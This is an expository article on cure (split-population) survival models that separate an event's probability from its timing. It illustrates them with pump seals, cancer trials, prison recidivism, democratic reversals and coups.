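# Whether and when: separate effects on an event's probability and its timing in cure models

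## Events that may never happen and the two-part model

Cure models are statistical models of the time until an event in populations where some members will never have the event. The name comes from medicine, where the event is often the return of a disease and patients who never relapse count as cured. In *Cure models in survival analysis*, Amico and Van Keilegom (2017) list many uses outside medicine, including modeling the time until an unemployed person finds a job, a bank goes bankrupt or someone marries. Economists call them split population models, and engineers call them limited-failure population models. An analyst can use these models to estimate the chance that the event ever happens separately from the time it takes if it does. People who argue about a single future event, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-level ability at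 most mental work), can likewise disagree about whether it will happen, when, or both.

Suppose a factory buys two batches of 1,000 pumps and records when each pump's seal first fails. In one batch, 30% of the seals have a casting flaw. Half of the flawed seals that are still intact fail every six months, while the sound seals never fail. In the other batch, no seal has a flaw, but all of them wear, and 30% of those still intact fail every five years. After five years the factory has counted 300 failures in each batch, so that count alone can't show which batch is which. Over the next fifteen years it will count almost no more failures in the flawed batch and about 460 more in the other.

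The same ambiguity arises in real data. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, examine a trial of 164 patients who had surgery for lung cancer and then received radiotherapy, alone or with chemotherapy. Of the 86 patients on radiotherapy alone, 70 relapsed, and half of that group had relapsed by about 232 days. Of the 78 who also received chemotherapy, 54 relapsed, and half the group had relapsed by about 402 days. Clark and colleagues conclude that the combination "may be preventing or delaying relapse", which are very different benefits for a patient.

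### Survival, hazard and censoring

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a case has not yet had the event at time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. "Survival" is a technical term here, so a person still out of work after a year has "survived" a year of unemployment. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among the cases that have not yet had it. In the wearing batch the hazard is constant, at about 0.07 per year. Anyone who knows either function at all times can calculate the other.

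Such data are hard to analyze because of censoring, which occurs when observation ends before the event has been seen. A study may close, a patient may move away, or some other event may make further follow-up impossible. The investigators then know only that the event had not happened by a certain date, and not whether it ever would have. They cannot drop these cases, because the months without an event are information, and they cannot treat them as cases in which the event would never happen.

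The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier curve, an estimate of S(t) that uses each case for as long as it is under observation. If one of ten patients relapses in month three, the curve drops to 0.9. Two more patients then move away, and one of the seven still under observation relapses in month six. Six of those seven remain relapse-free, so the curve drops to 0.9 × 6/7, or about 0.77. Counting two relapses among ten patients would give 0.80, because it assumes that the two who moved reached month six without a relapse.

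When a population contains cured cases, a curve like this tends to fall for a while and then level off at a plateau. Analysts usually read the plateau's height as an estimate of the cured fraction, the share of cases that will never have the event. Amico and Van Keilegom give the example of 286 breast cancer patients, where the event is the spread of the cancer to distant parts of the body. The curve levels off at around 60% and stays there for some 2,770 days. Plateaus are often less clear than this. Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, analyse 672 patients who had radiotherapy for tonsil cancer, 206 of whom had a recurrence in the same place. The curve is roughly level from about three years on, but the last three recurrences came at 4.9, 5.1 and 8.2 years.

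A censored case is not necessarily cured. Amico and Van Keilegom simulated 300 cases from a model in which 32% are cured and 40% are censored. The other 8% would have had the event if observation had continued. If the plateau of a survival curve includes such cases, it lies above the true cured fraction. How far we can rule this out depends on the length of follow-up.

### The mixture formula

The most common cure model treats the population as a mixture of cured cases and susceptible ones, where a susceptible (or uncured) case is one that will have the event at some finite time. Its formula is

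S(t) = (1 − p) + p·S_u(t)

Here p is the probability that a case is susceptible, and S_u(t) is the survival function among susceptible cases. The formula adds the probabilities of the two ways a case can be event-free at time t. The case may be cured, with probability 1 − p, and is then certain to be event-free. Or it may be susceptible but not yet have had the event, with probability p S_u(t). *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) writes the model in the same notation.

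For the flawed batch of pumps, p is 0.30 and S_u(t) halves every six months. In the wearing batch every seal is susceptible, so p is 1, the first term is zero and S(t) equals S_u(t). Ordinary survival models are the special case in which p is 1.

| Years | Flawed seals still intact, S_u(t) | Flawed batch, 0.70 + 0.30·S_u(t) | Wearing batch, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.775 | 0.931 |
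| 2 | 0.063 | 0.719 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.700 | 0.490 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.700 | 0.240 |

The curve for the flawed batch levels off at 0.70 because only the second term of the formula, 0.30·S_u(t), changes with time. As the flawed seals fail, that term falls towards zero, leaving 1 − p. The two batches have the same survival probability at five years and at no other time after the start, so comparing them only at five years would miss how their survival differs over time.

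The hazard of the batch as a whole can give the false impression that individual seals become safer over time. Each flawed seal has a constant hazard of about 1.4 per year, but the hazard for sound and flawed seals together falls from about 0.42 per year at the start to below 0.04 after two years. It falls because the flawed seals fail and drop out, so the seals that remain are nearly all sound.

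For p to mean the chance of ever having the event, S_u(t) must eventually fall to zero, a property statisticians call being proper. Without this requirement, one could also describe the flawed batch with p = 0.375 and an S_u(t) that falls only to 0.20. A fifth of the supposedly susceptible seals would then never fail, and the share of all seals that fail would be 0.375 × 0.80, which is 0.30 again. With a suitable S_u(t), the population curve would match the original at every moment, so no amount of data could favour one value of p over the other. The requirement removes this ambiguity by counting every case that never has the event as cured. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) states the same condition in terms of probability mass, which totals 1 for the event times of susceptible cases and only p for those of the whole population.

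An event proves that a case was susceptible, but a censored case may be susceptible or cured, and the formula gives the probability of each. A seal from the flawed batch has a 30% chance of being flawed when the factory installs it. If it is still intact after one year, the chance is 0.30 × 0.25 divided by 0.775, or about 10%. After two years it is below 3%. Sy and Taylor's estimation algorithm uses this calculation to count each censored case as fractionally susceptible, re-estimates both parts of the model from those fractions, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Because the fractions are averages over similar cases, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues regard the model as a description of proportions in a population and a poor tool for classifying individuals.

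Nobody is immune to death, so "cured" cannot mean immune when death is the event. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues suggest that the cured fraction then represents long-term survivors, people whose hazard has become negligible after enough time. They distinguish this from the clinical custom of declaring a cancer patient cured after, say, five years, since that may not be long enough for all susceptible patients to have had the event.

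A case can also become cured during follow-up. Bladt and Yslas (2026), in *Cure models*, set up a model in which a case moves at random between hidden states and can enter a state of permanent immunity. They prove that the population curve still takes the form (1 − p) + p·S_u(t), where p is now the chance, judged from the start, that the event will ever happen.

### Incidence and latency

Sy and Taylor call the two parts of the formula incidence and latency. Incidence, the probability p, concerns whether the event can occur. Latency, the distribution of event times described by S_u(t), concerns when the event will occur, given that it can. Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli (2025) still use these terms in *Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models*, applying "incidence" to the probability of being uncured and "latency" to the survival of the uncured.

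Epidemiologists use the word "incidence" differently. The CDC's *Incidence Rate* defines an incidence rate as the number of new cases in a period divided by the number of people at risk, which mixes how many people will ever fall ill with how soon they do. "Cumulative incidence" is closer to p. Clark and colleagues define it as 1 − S(t), the share of people who have had the event by time t. In their data on 825 women with ovarian cancer, where the event is death, it reaches 71% at five years. In a mixture model, cumulative incidence equals p × (1 − S_u(t)), so it approaches p only once nearly all susceptible people have had the event. *A Bayesian Prevalence Incidence Cure model for estimating survival* (2026) uses the epidemiologists' sense within a cure model, dividing patients into those who already have the disease at the start, "incident" cases who develop it later, and the cured.

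Some papers model the cure probability, 1 − p, instead of p, and a few, including *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of the methods literature, call it "incidence". A factor that raises p lowers 1 − p. In a logistic regression, the usual way of relating a probability to the traits of a case, the factor's coefficient therefore keeps its size but changes its sign. A reader who misses the switch will mistake a harmful factor for a protective one. From here on, incidence always means p, the probability that the event ever occurs.

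### Origins

Boag proposed the model in 1949 after noticing that the survival times of patients who died of cancer roughly followed a lognormal curve, which is skewed with a long right tail. He reasoned that if doctors had treated most of a sample early, a review ten years later would find deaths in that pattern and a large group alive without symptoms, and it would be natural to conclude that treatment had cured that group. He fitted the model to follow-up data on 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues later used the plateau in his data to estimate a cured fraction of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.48. Berkson and Gage published a version with exponential event times in 1952. In these early models, every patient had the same p and the same S_u(t). In 1982, Farewell let patients' characteristics affect both parts, using logistic regression for incidence and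 a Weibull distribution, a flexible family of curves, for latency. In 1992, Kuk and Chen replaced the Weibull part with Cox regression, which estimates how a factor multiplies the hazard without assuming a shape for the hazard over time.

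## How one factor can change the probability, the timing or both

A treatment or a personal trait can enter both parts of a cure model, with one coefficient for its effect on whether the event happens (incidence) and another for its effect on when it happens, if it does (latency). In *The standard cure model with a linear hazard*, Stoltenberg (2020) describes logistic regression for incidence and Cox regression for latency as the most common choice.

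### The two regressions

Logistic regression works with odds, here the probability that the event ever happens divided by the probability that it never does. For a single factor x, the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b·x

The intercept b₀ sets the odds for cases with x = 0. Each unit of x adds b to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(b), the odds ratio. Suppose a pump maker switches to a cheaper alloy (x = 1) and b is 0.69, so the odds ratio is 2. If 30% of the old seals had a flaw, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86 and the share of flawed seals rises to 46%. If the share had started at 80%, the same odds ratio would have raised it only to 89%. A reader needs the starting probability as well as the odds ratio to work out how many more events to expect.

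For latency, Cox regression multiplies the hazard of the susceptible cases:

h_u(t) = h₀(t)·exp(β·x)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard of a susceptible case with x = 0. The multiplier exp(β) is called the conditional hazard ratio because it compares only susceptible cases. If the ratio is 0.5, susceptible cases that haven't yet had the event have it at half the baseline rate, and their survival function is the baseline S₀(t) raised to the power 0.5. A flawed seal that had a 25% chance of lasting a year now has a 50% chance, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Every flawed seal still fails eventually, because S₀(t) falls to zero and so does any positive power of it. The coefficient β therefore affects when events happen but not how many eventually happen.

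Putting the two regressions into the mixture formula gives

S(t) = (1 − p) + p·S₀(t)^exp(β·x)

where p depends on x through the logistic part. With several factors, each regression has one term per factor. The two lists of factors can be identical, overlap in part or have nothing in common.

Neither coefficient means the same as an ordinary Cox hazard ratio, as Sy and Taylor point out. An ordinary Cox regression compares event rates among everyone who has not yet had the event, including cured cases. If a factor only lowers p, its conditional hazard ratio is exactly 1, but an ordinary Cox regression will give a ratio below 1 because fewer people in that group can have the event at all. If a factor only slows events, the two groups run out of susceptible cases at different speeds, so the ratio of their overall event rates changes over time. Stoltenberg's formulas show that an event-free case's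 log-odds of being susceptible fall by exactly the cumulative hazard for a susceptible case. For the flawed pumps, this hazard is 1.39 after a year, which divides the odds by four, from 0.43 to 0.11.

The other common choice for latency is an accelerated failure time model, which *An Accelerated Failure Time Cure Model with Shifted Gamma Frailty* lists alongside proportional hazards as an option for the uncured. In this model, the factor stretches or compresses the time to the event. If it doubles event times and half of the susceptible cases would otherwise have had the event by month eight, half will now have had it by month sixteen. This effect is easier to interpret as a delay than a hazard ratio. Halving a constant hazard doubles the event times, but halving a hazard that grows with the square of time lengthens them by only 26%. A conditional hazard ratio of 0.5 can therefore correspond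 to a long delay or a fairly short one.

Huang, Yu and Liu (2026) write in *Single-index Semiparametric Transformation Cure Models with Interval-censored Data* that statisticians have tried many other models for latency but fewer for incidence. Their model replaces the logistic curve with one estimated from the data, so p can rise and then fall as a weighted sum of traits increases.

### Patterns of effect

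Suppose that without some factor, half of all cases are susceptible (p = 0.50), and each year half of the susceptible cases that are still event-free have the event. The table shows the share of all cases still event-free when the factor halves the odds of ever having the event (p falls to 0.33), halves the hazard among susceptible cases, or does both. In the last row, the factor halves the hazard but doubles the odds, so p rises to 0.67.

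| Effect of the factor | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fewer events (incidence only) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Later events (latency only) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fewer and later events | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| More events, but later | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

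A factor that acts on incidence alone moves the plateau. Its curve separates from the baseline curve and stays separate, and half of the cases that have the event still have it in the first year. If a factor acts on latency alone, the gap between the curves widens to a maximum of 0.125 at two years and then closes, because both curves approach the same plateau. At two years, the two factors leave the same share of cases event-free, although only the incidence factor has permanently prevented any events.

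When the factor makes events both rarer and later, the gap grows to 0.22 at a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.17 as the postponed events occur. An early analysis of such data would overstate the lasting benefit.

Opposite effects can make the curves cross, but only if the delay is strong enough. In the last row, the factor raises p by a third but halves the rate, so early events are fewer than they would be without it. The factor looks protective for about 3.2 years and harmful from then on. If it had slowed the rate by only a tenth, events would have been more frequent from the start and its curve would have stayed below the baseline throughout.

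### Radiotherapy for tonsil cancer

Sy and Taylor's data on tonsil cancer contain several of these patterns. The 672 patients came from nine institutions around the world and were treated between 1976 and 1985, and 206 of them had a recurrence. The purpose of the study was to compare radiation regimens. Sy and Taylor put six factors into both parts of the model: tumor stage (T1 to T4), whether the cancer had reached the neck lymph nodes, total radiation dose, the number of days treatment lasted, sex and age.

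For cancer treated with radiation, there is a biological reason to expect different factors to affect whether the cancer returns and when. Whether it returns depends on whether the radiation killed every cancer cell, so stage, lymph node involvement and treatment should affect incidence, the probability of recurrence. If some cells survive, the time to recurrence depends on how fast they grow, which may depend on traits of the patient such as age.

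The next table shows the estimates as ratios, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors. The last column comes from an ordinary Cox regression on the same patients.

| Factor | Odds ratio for recurrence | Conditional hazard ratio | Ordinary Cox hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, per gray | 0.93 (0.89–0.96) | 1.00 (0.97–1.02) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
| Treatment duration, per 10 days | 1.59 (1.24–2.04) | 0.99 (0.85–1.16) | 1.32 (1.15–1.52) |
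| Age, per 10 years | 1.14 (0.95–1.38) | 0.74 (0.61–0.89) | 1.03 (0.91–1.17) |
| Cancer in neck nodes | 1.43 (0.96–2.13) | 1.40 (0.97–2.03) | 1.45 (1.08–1.93) |
| Stage T4 against T1 | 9.0 (3.9–20.9) | 1.47 (0.69–3.11) | 6.4 (3.4–12.2) |
| Male sex | 1.12 (0.74–1.71) | 1.07 (0.72–1.57) | 1.10 (0.82–1.49) |

Dose and duration follow the incidence-only pattern. The incidence coefficient for dose is −0.077 per gray, the unit of absorbed radiation (standard error 0.018). Ten extra gray would multiply the odds of recurrence by 0.46, lowering a patient's chance from 40% to about 24%. The latency coefficient is −0.005 (0.014), so a higher dose has no clear effect on the timing of the recurrences it fails to prevent. For ten extra gray, though, the interval for the conditional hazard ratio runs from about 0.72 to 1.25, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Spreading the treatment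 over ten more days raises the odds of recurrence by 59% (coefficient 0.463, standard error 0.127), again with no clear effect on timing. The ordinary Cox regression also detects an association with both treatment variables, but its hazard ratios of 0.95 and 1.32 can't show whether the effect is on how many patients relapse or on when they relapse.

The ordinary Cox regression misses the effect of age. Its coefficient is 0.032 per decade with a standard error of 0.065, which looks like no effect. In the cure model, the latency coefficient is −0.303 (0.097), so each extra decade lowers the rate of recurrence among susceptible patients by about 26%. The incidence coefficient of 0.134 (0.097) suggests more recurrences in older patients but isn't statistically significant. Sy and Taylor consider later recurrence in older patients biologically plausible, because it fits how fast they expect surviving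 tumor cells to grow.

The two effects can cancel. Suppose a 50-year-old has a 30% chance of recurrence and an 80-year-old is otherwise the same. On the point estimates, the older patient's chance is 39%, but their hazard if susceptible is only 0.40 times the younger patient's. By the time 15% of the 50-year-olds have relapsed, fewer than 10% of the 80-year-olds have. When the younger group reaches 27%, the older group is at 24%. The curves then cross, ending at 30% for the younger group and 39% for the older. A single hazard ratio averages the early period, when older patients do better, with the late period, when they do worse.

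The evidence that older patients have later recurrences is stronger than the evidence that more of them eventually have one. The interval for age's odds ratio includes 1, so the higher final total for older patients, and the crossing of the curves that depends on it, may be due to chance. The far end of the fitted curves also depends heavily on one patient. The last recurrence, at 8.2 years, produces a large jump in the curve for 80-year-olds, and the jump shrinks a good deal when Sy and Taylor leave that patient out. The estimates barely change when they replace the Cox part with a Weibull distribution, which gives age a latency coefficient of −0.323 and an incidence coefficient of 0.117.

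Tumor stage and node status affect both the probability of recurrence and its timing. The odds of recurrence rise steadily from T1 to T4, but the effect on timing doesn't follow the same order. Among susceptible patients, those with T2 tumors relapse later than those with T1 tumors, and those with T4 tumors relapse sooner. Cancer in the neck nodes is estimated to make recurrence both more likely and earlier, and Sy and Taylor call both effects marginally significant. The ordinary Cox ratio for nodes is about the same size as these two estimates, but its interval is narrower and excludes 1. When a factor affects probability and timing in the same direction, the effect can be easier to detect with one coefficient than with two, but one coefficient doesn't show whether the factor affects probability, timing or both.

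Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026) also find an effect on incidence with no clear effect on timing. In *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*, they study 429 patients from a trial of chemotherapy for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects children and young adults. Doctors call a patient's response good if chemotherapy before surgery has killed more than 90% of the tumor. A good response multiplies the odds of later recurrence by 0.29, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.52. Among patients who are not cured, the hazard ratio for a good response is 0.87, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.35. Good responders are clearly more likely to be cured, but there is no clear evidence that a good response delays relapse in patients who are not cured.

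### Models with one coefficient for both effects

Not every cure model can separate the two effects. The main alternative to the mixture model is the promotion-time model, which *No cure for cure models* treats as the second of two approaches. Bremhorst and Lambert (2013), in *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines*, explain its biological origin. Each patient has a random number of cancerous cells, with mean θ, and each cell takes a random time to grow into a detectable tumor. The event happens when the first cell produces a tumor, and a patient with no cancerous cells is cured. If F(t) is the probability that a given cell has produced a tumor by time t, then S(t) = exp(−θF(t)) and the cured fraction is exp(−θ). In the basic version, factors act only on θ. A higher θ leaves fewer patients with no cancerous cells. It also brings the event forward for the rest,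 because the first tumor tends to appear sooner when more cells can produce one. Suppose half of the remaining cells produce a tumor each year. Raising θ from 0.69 to 2.77 then raises the chance of the event from 50% to 94% and cuts the median time among those who have it from about nine months to four and a half. The ratio of the two groups' hazards stays constant, so one coefficient describes the factor's whole effect. This version can't represent a factor that makes recurrence more likely but later, as age may do in tonsil cancer, or one that changes only the timing. To allow for these cases, Bremhorst and Lambert add a second set of coefficients that act on the growth time of each cell.

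### Choosing which factors go in which part

Letting each factor affect both parts of the model doubles the number of coefficients it needs. Sy and Taylor's model has 17 regression coefficients, including an intercept and, in each part, three coefficients for stage, and 206 recurrences from which to estimate them. They warn that this flexibility "opens up the possibility of overparameterization", meaning more parameters than can be estimated reliably from the data. In their experience the incidence part is usually of more scientific interest, and when it is, they suggest including few or no factors in the latency part.

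Leaving a factor out of one part of the model means assuming that it has no effect there. This assumption can mislead when follow-up is short. In the table of patterns, 59% of cases are event-free at five years with a factor that only delays events, compared with 52% without it. An analyst who ended follow-up then and let the factor affect only incidence would wrongly conclude that it had prevented some of the events it delayed.

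Arano, Sugimoto and colleagues (2010), in *Practical application of cure mixture model for long-term censored survivor data*, turned Sy and Taylor's advice into explicit rules. They always put treatment in the incidence part, put as few factors as possible in the latency part, and allowed no factor in both. They chose among the permitted models with Akaike's information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They analysed a 16-week trial in which 235 patients who had responded to the antidepressant sertraline either stayed on it or switched to a placebo. Ten of the 117 on sertraline relapsed, as did 23 of the 118 on placebo. In the selected model, sertraline multiplies the odds of eventual relapse by about 0.31.

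The rules suited the study's aim of learning how well sertraline prevents relapse, but they ruled out in advance any finding that the drug delays it. They also allowed sex to affect either the probability of relapse or its timing, but not both. The selected model puts sex in the latency part, where susceptible women relapse at about seven times the rate of susceptible men, and so assumes that men and women are equally likely to be susceptible. But ordinary logistic regression on the same patients also linked sex to whether they relapsed at all during the trial. With 33 relapses in 16 weeks, the data can hardly show whether women are more likely to relapse or just relapse sooner.

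Even this sparse model became unstable when Arano and colleagues refined it. They divided patients into two groups by the severity of their depression at the start of the 16 weeks and let the effect of treatment differ between the groups. The treatment coefficient, on the log-odds of cure, rose from 1.2 to 31, with a standard error of 10. Taken literally, the estimates imply that sertraline multiplies the odds of cure by about 28 trillion in patients with milder symptoms and by about two in the others. Sy and Taylor note that estimates can grow without limit when a small sample contains very few events, and something similar probably happened here. The refined model still scored better on Akaike's criterion, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the individual coefficients are meaningful.

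In the osteosarcoma study, Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues used earlier clinical findings and statistical tests to decide where each factor belonged. They put response to chemotherapy in both parts, sex only in incidence and type of treatment only in latency. They also fitted a fuller model with every factor in both parts, and its intervals were wider. The interval for the odds ratio of a good response, for example, ran from 0.09 to 0.42. This comparison overstates how much putting factors in both parts widens the intervals, because the fuller model also lets the effect of response differ between treatments, so its odds ratio applies only to patients on the standard regimen. In their simulations, which give a cleaner test, adding one irrelevant factor to each part of a correct model widened the interval for the intercept by about 13% and those for the other coefficients by only 3% to 6%,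 in samples with no missing data. Adding more factors would widen the intervals further.

They left treatment out of the incidence part of the smaller model because earlier analyses had found no clear evidence that it affected cure, with wide intervals that included no effect. In the fuller model, the intensified regimen has an odds ratio of 0.53 for recurrence among patients with a poor response (interval 0.25 to 1.10), so the data are compatible with either no effect on cure or a large one. The smaller model reports only a hazard ratio of 0.81 for patients who are not cured (0.55 to 1.20), and a reader could easily take the missing incidence estimate as a sign that the regimen doesn't affect cure.

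The choice of factors in one part of the model can also affect the estimates in the other. *A two step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models (2024)* warns that in samples of ordinary size, the usual fitting algorithm can give unstable incidence estimates that vary with the factors in the latency part. A conclusion about cure is therefore worth rechecking with different latency factors.

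Some statisticians use an automatic procedure to choose which factors to keep in each part of the model. *Variable selection in frailty mixture cure models via penalized likelihood estimation* (Tawiah, Ng and McLachlan, 2025) reviews methods that penalise the size of each coefficient and so shrink the weakest ones to exactly zero, separately for incidence and latency. The paper's own method handles events that can recur in the same person and adds a term for each patient's unmeasured traits. The same term enters both regressions, so an unmeasured trait that doubles the odds of another event also doubles its hazard. As in the promotion-time model, the two effects can then only go in the same direction. Measured factors can still have opposite effects, but the model cannot represent an unmeasured factor with opposite effects, such as those age seems to have in tonsil cancer.

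Anyone who wants to know whether a factor prevents events or delays them has to keep it in both parts of the model, and this requires more informative data. Bremhorst and Lambert prove that, in their extended promotion-time model, the data can determine both sets of coefficients, even when the same factors appear in each, if follow-up is long enough for every susceptible case to have had the event. If follow-up is shorter, their proof covers only the effects of the factors, and only when no factor appears in both sets.

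## Repeat offending and the survival of democracies

Some people released from prison never go back, and others return within weeks or after many years. In *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, Schmidt and Witte (1987) used the two-part model to study everyone released from North Carolina's prisons between July 1977 and June 1978. They knew of no earlier use of the model in economics. The paper appeared in the Journal of Econometrics in 1989.

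### Return to prison in North Carolina

Schmidt and Witte searched the state's prison records in April 1984, 70 to 81 months after the releases. They had about 9,300 usable records, but half lacked some information, usually about alcohol or drug use. They dropped the incomplete records, accepting that this might bias the results. They randomly split the other 4,618 people into a group of 1,540 for fitting their models and a group of 3,078 for testing the predictions.

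About 37% of the first group had returned by the end of follow-up. The hazard of return rose, then fell quickly. Ordinary survival models, which assume that everyone eventually returns, fitted this pattern badly. An exponential model implied that 94% would be back within 25 years, and a lognormal model 78%. When Schmidt and Witte added the probability p to the lognormal model, they estimated that 45% would ever return. In the test group, the largest gap between the predicted and actual share back in prison by any given month fell from 3.7 percentage points to 0.5.

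They then let nine characteristics affect both p and the time to return. Their coefficients describe the chance of never returning, so the table reverses the signs to give odds ratios for returning. The last column shows how each characteristic multiplies the time to return among people who return. "Unclear" marks effects not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio for ever returning | Time to return multiplied by |
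|---|---|---|
| Ten years older at release | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| One more year served | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| Serious alcohol problem | 1.56 | 0.73 |
| Use of hard drugs | 1.58 | Unclear |
| Male | 2.41 | Unclear |
| Black | 1.91 | Unclear |
| Felony rather than misdemeanor | Unclear | 1.99 |
| Crime against property | Unclear | 0.57 |

The ninth characteristic, the number of previous incarcerations, made return both more likely and sooner. Schmidt and Witte concluded that they could separate the two kinds of effect. Their evidence for the effects they found is good, but their evidence that the other effects are absent is weaker. The odds ratio for a felony is 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 1.07, so people convicted of felonies, who return later, may well also return less often. For men, the interval for the effect on timing runs from about 0.3 to 2.8, which includes large effects in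 either direction.

Their simpler models let characteristics affect either p or timing, but not both. In the timing-only model, users of hard drugs appear to return in about 27% less time than other people. In the full model, that difference disappears and drug use raises the odds of ever returning. The timing-only model also puts the share who will ever return at 71%. It can represent a group with few returns only as a slow group, so it predicts that many of that group's returns will come after the records end. The model where characteristics affect only p fits the data better.

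The results for timing also depend on the assumed latency distribution. In the lognormal model, five more previous incarcerations shorten the time to return by about 28%. With an exponential distribution, they leave it almost unchanged. The timing effects of age and alcohol stay roughly the same size but are no longer significant, while all seven significant effects on the probability of return remain significant. The lognormal model fits clearly better, which is some reason to trust its timing estimates. But a researcher who had tried only the exponential would have reported that a prison record affects whether people return but not when.

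Modeling whether people return separately from when they return improved forecasts of how many would be back by a given month, but did little to improve forecasts of who they would be. Schmidt and Witte used an ordinary Cox model to pick out the 1,127 people in the test group with the highest predicted risk, and 532 of them (47%) did not return. Of the 1,951 others, 540 (28%) did return. The two-part models made about as many errors because they ranked people in nearly the same order.

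At the time, some American policymakers favoured "selective incapacitation", which meant identifying the offenders most likely to reoffend and keeping them in prison. The models' error rates were lower than in earlier studies, but Schmidt and Witte thought them far too high to justify such a policy. Even among the 31 people with the highest predicted risk, five did not return to prison. The models were better at finding people who would stay out. Only 13% of the lowest-risk tenth returned.

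*Predicting Recidivism Using Survival Models* (Schmidt and Witte, 1988) adds a second cohort, released in 1979 and 1980, and again finds that allowing for people who never return greatly improves predictions of timing. *Improving Predictions of Offender Recidivism and Patterns of Offender Crime*, Witte's report on a follow-up project with Chung and Schmidt, lists young offenders, drug users and people without prior convictions as groups for whom the predictions were poor. The team reproduced the earlier calculations and looked for nonlinear effects. In the 1978 cohort, people who had both served 30 months or less and never been in prison before returned at a lower rate, though neither trait had a clear effect alone. The basic coefficients were similar in the second cohort. But these analyses used Cox regression with one coefficient per factor, so they don't test whether the division between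 probability and timing would replicate in new data.

The study's records cover only North Carolina's prisons, so the people who "never" return include those who went to prison in another state or died. Schmidt and Witte expected few imprisonments in other states but a death rate considerably above that of the general population. Some of the apparent benefit of being older may therefore reflect deaths. A return to prison also depends on decisions by police, courts and parole authorities, so the higher odds for Black prisoners may partly reflect how officials treated them. The model's 45% includes returns that had not yet been observed, about one in five of the total.

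### Which democracies are safe, and when the others fall

A democracy that has lasted thirty years may be secure or just lucky. Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, used a split-population model to distinguish the two. Consolidated democracies correspond to cured patients and will not revert to authoritarian rule. The rest are susceptible and survive only while circumstances favour them.

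Svolik found that the level of economic development, the type of executive and the type of authoritarian regime that came before affect whether a democracy consolidates, but not how soon an unconsolidated democracy falls. Only recessions are associated with the timing of a fall.

Suppose 60% of poor democracies and 10% of rich ones are unconsolidated, and an unconsolidated democracy has a 4% chance of falling in a normal year and an 8% chance in a recession. In the first year, a recession raises the average risk from 2.4% to 4.8% among poor democracies and from 0.4% to 0.8% among rich ones. Wealth does not affect when an unconsolidated democracy falls, but a recession adds six times as much risk for a poor democracy as for a rich one, because the poor one is six times as likely to be unconsolidated.

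The risk also changes with age. After twenty normal years, the share of surviving poor democracies that are unconsolidated drops from 60% to about 40%, because many of the vulnerable ones have already fallen. Svolik argues that earlier studies, which treated all democracies as at risk, greatly underestimated the danger of early reversals and overestimated the danger of late ones.

Nobody can observe that a democracy is consolidated. Every surviving democracy is a censored case, and Svolik's model estimates the consolidated share from the pattern of reversals so far. A consolidated democracy, in this sense, is one that would never revert under conditions like those in the historical record. The estimate does not account for new kinds of threats that could bring down democracies the old ones could not.

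### Coups and other irregular changes of leader

Political scientists who study coups drew a similar distinction before they had a model that matched it. Belkin and Schofer argued in 2003 that structural conditions, such as weak civil society and a history of coups, put a regime at risk, and that triggers determine when a coup comes but produce none without those conditions. They tested the argument with logistic regression, which gives every country some risk of a coup.

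*Splitting it Up* (Beger, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data with a split-population model. The data cover 162 countries from 1960 to 2000, with 290 coups in 5,463 country-years. A country starts a new spell after each coup, so Portugal contributes one spell that ends with a coup in 1975 and another that runs from 1976 to 2000 without one. An immune case is therefore one that will have no further coup, even if the country has had coups before.

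The estimates for timing are much more certain than those for whether a country is at risk. Military rule multiplies the expected time to a coup by 0.32, with a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.49, and each extra point on a measure of instability shortens it by about 9%. In the risk part of the model, Belkin and Schofer's index of structural risk has a coefficient of 0.59 with a standard error of 0.32. It has the expected sign, but neither it nor any other coefficient in that part is significant at the 5% level. Military rule has an estimated odds ratio of about 50,000, but its interval extends below 0.001. Beger and colleagues interpret this as a higher risk of a coup under military regimes, which is plausible, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish it.

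They also compared two latency distributions. The Weibull hazard can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay constant, while the log-logistic hazard can rise to a peak and then fall. The two distributions fit almost equally well, so these data cannot show whether the danger of a coup peaks some time after the last one.

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, used the same kind of model for forecasting. They forecast a wider category of events than coups, covering any change of leader that breaks a state's own rules or conventions, including removals by rebellion or mass protest. Their monthly data on up to 168 countries include 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. They built seven models around themes such as protest, internal conflict and events in neighbouring countries, then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to models that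 had predicted well and whose predictions differed from the others'.

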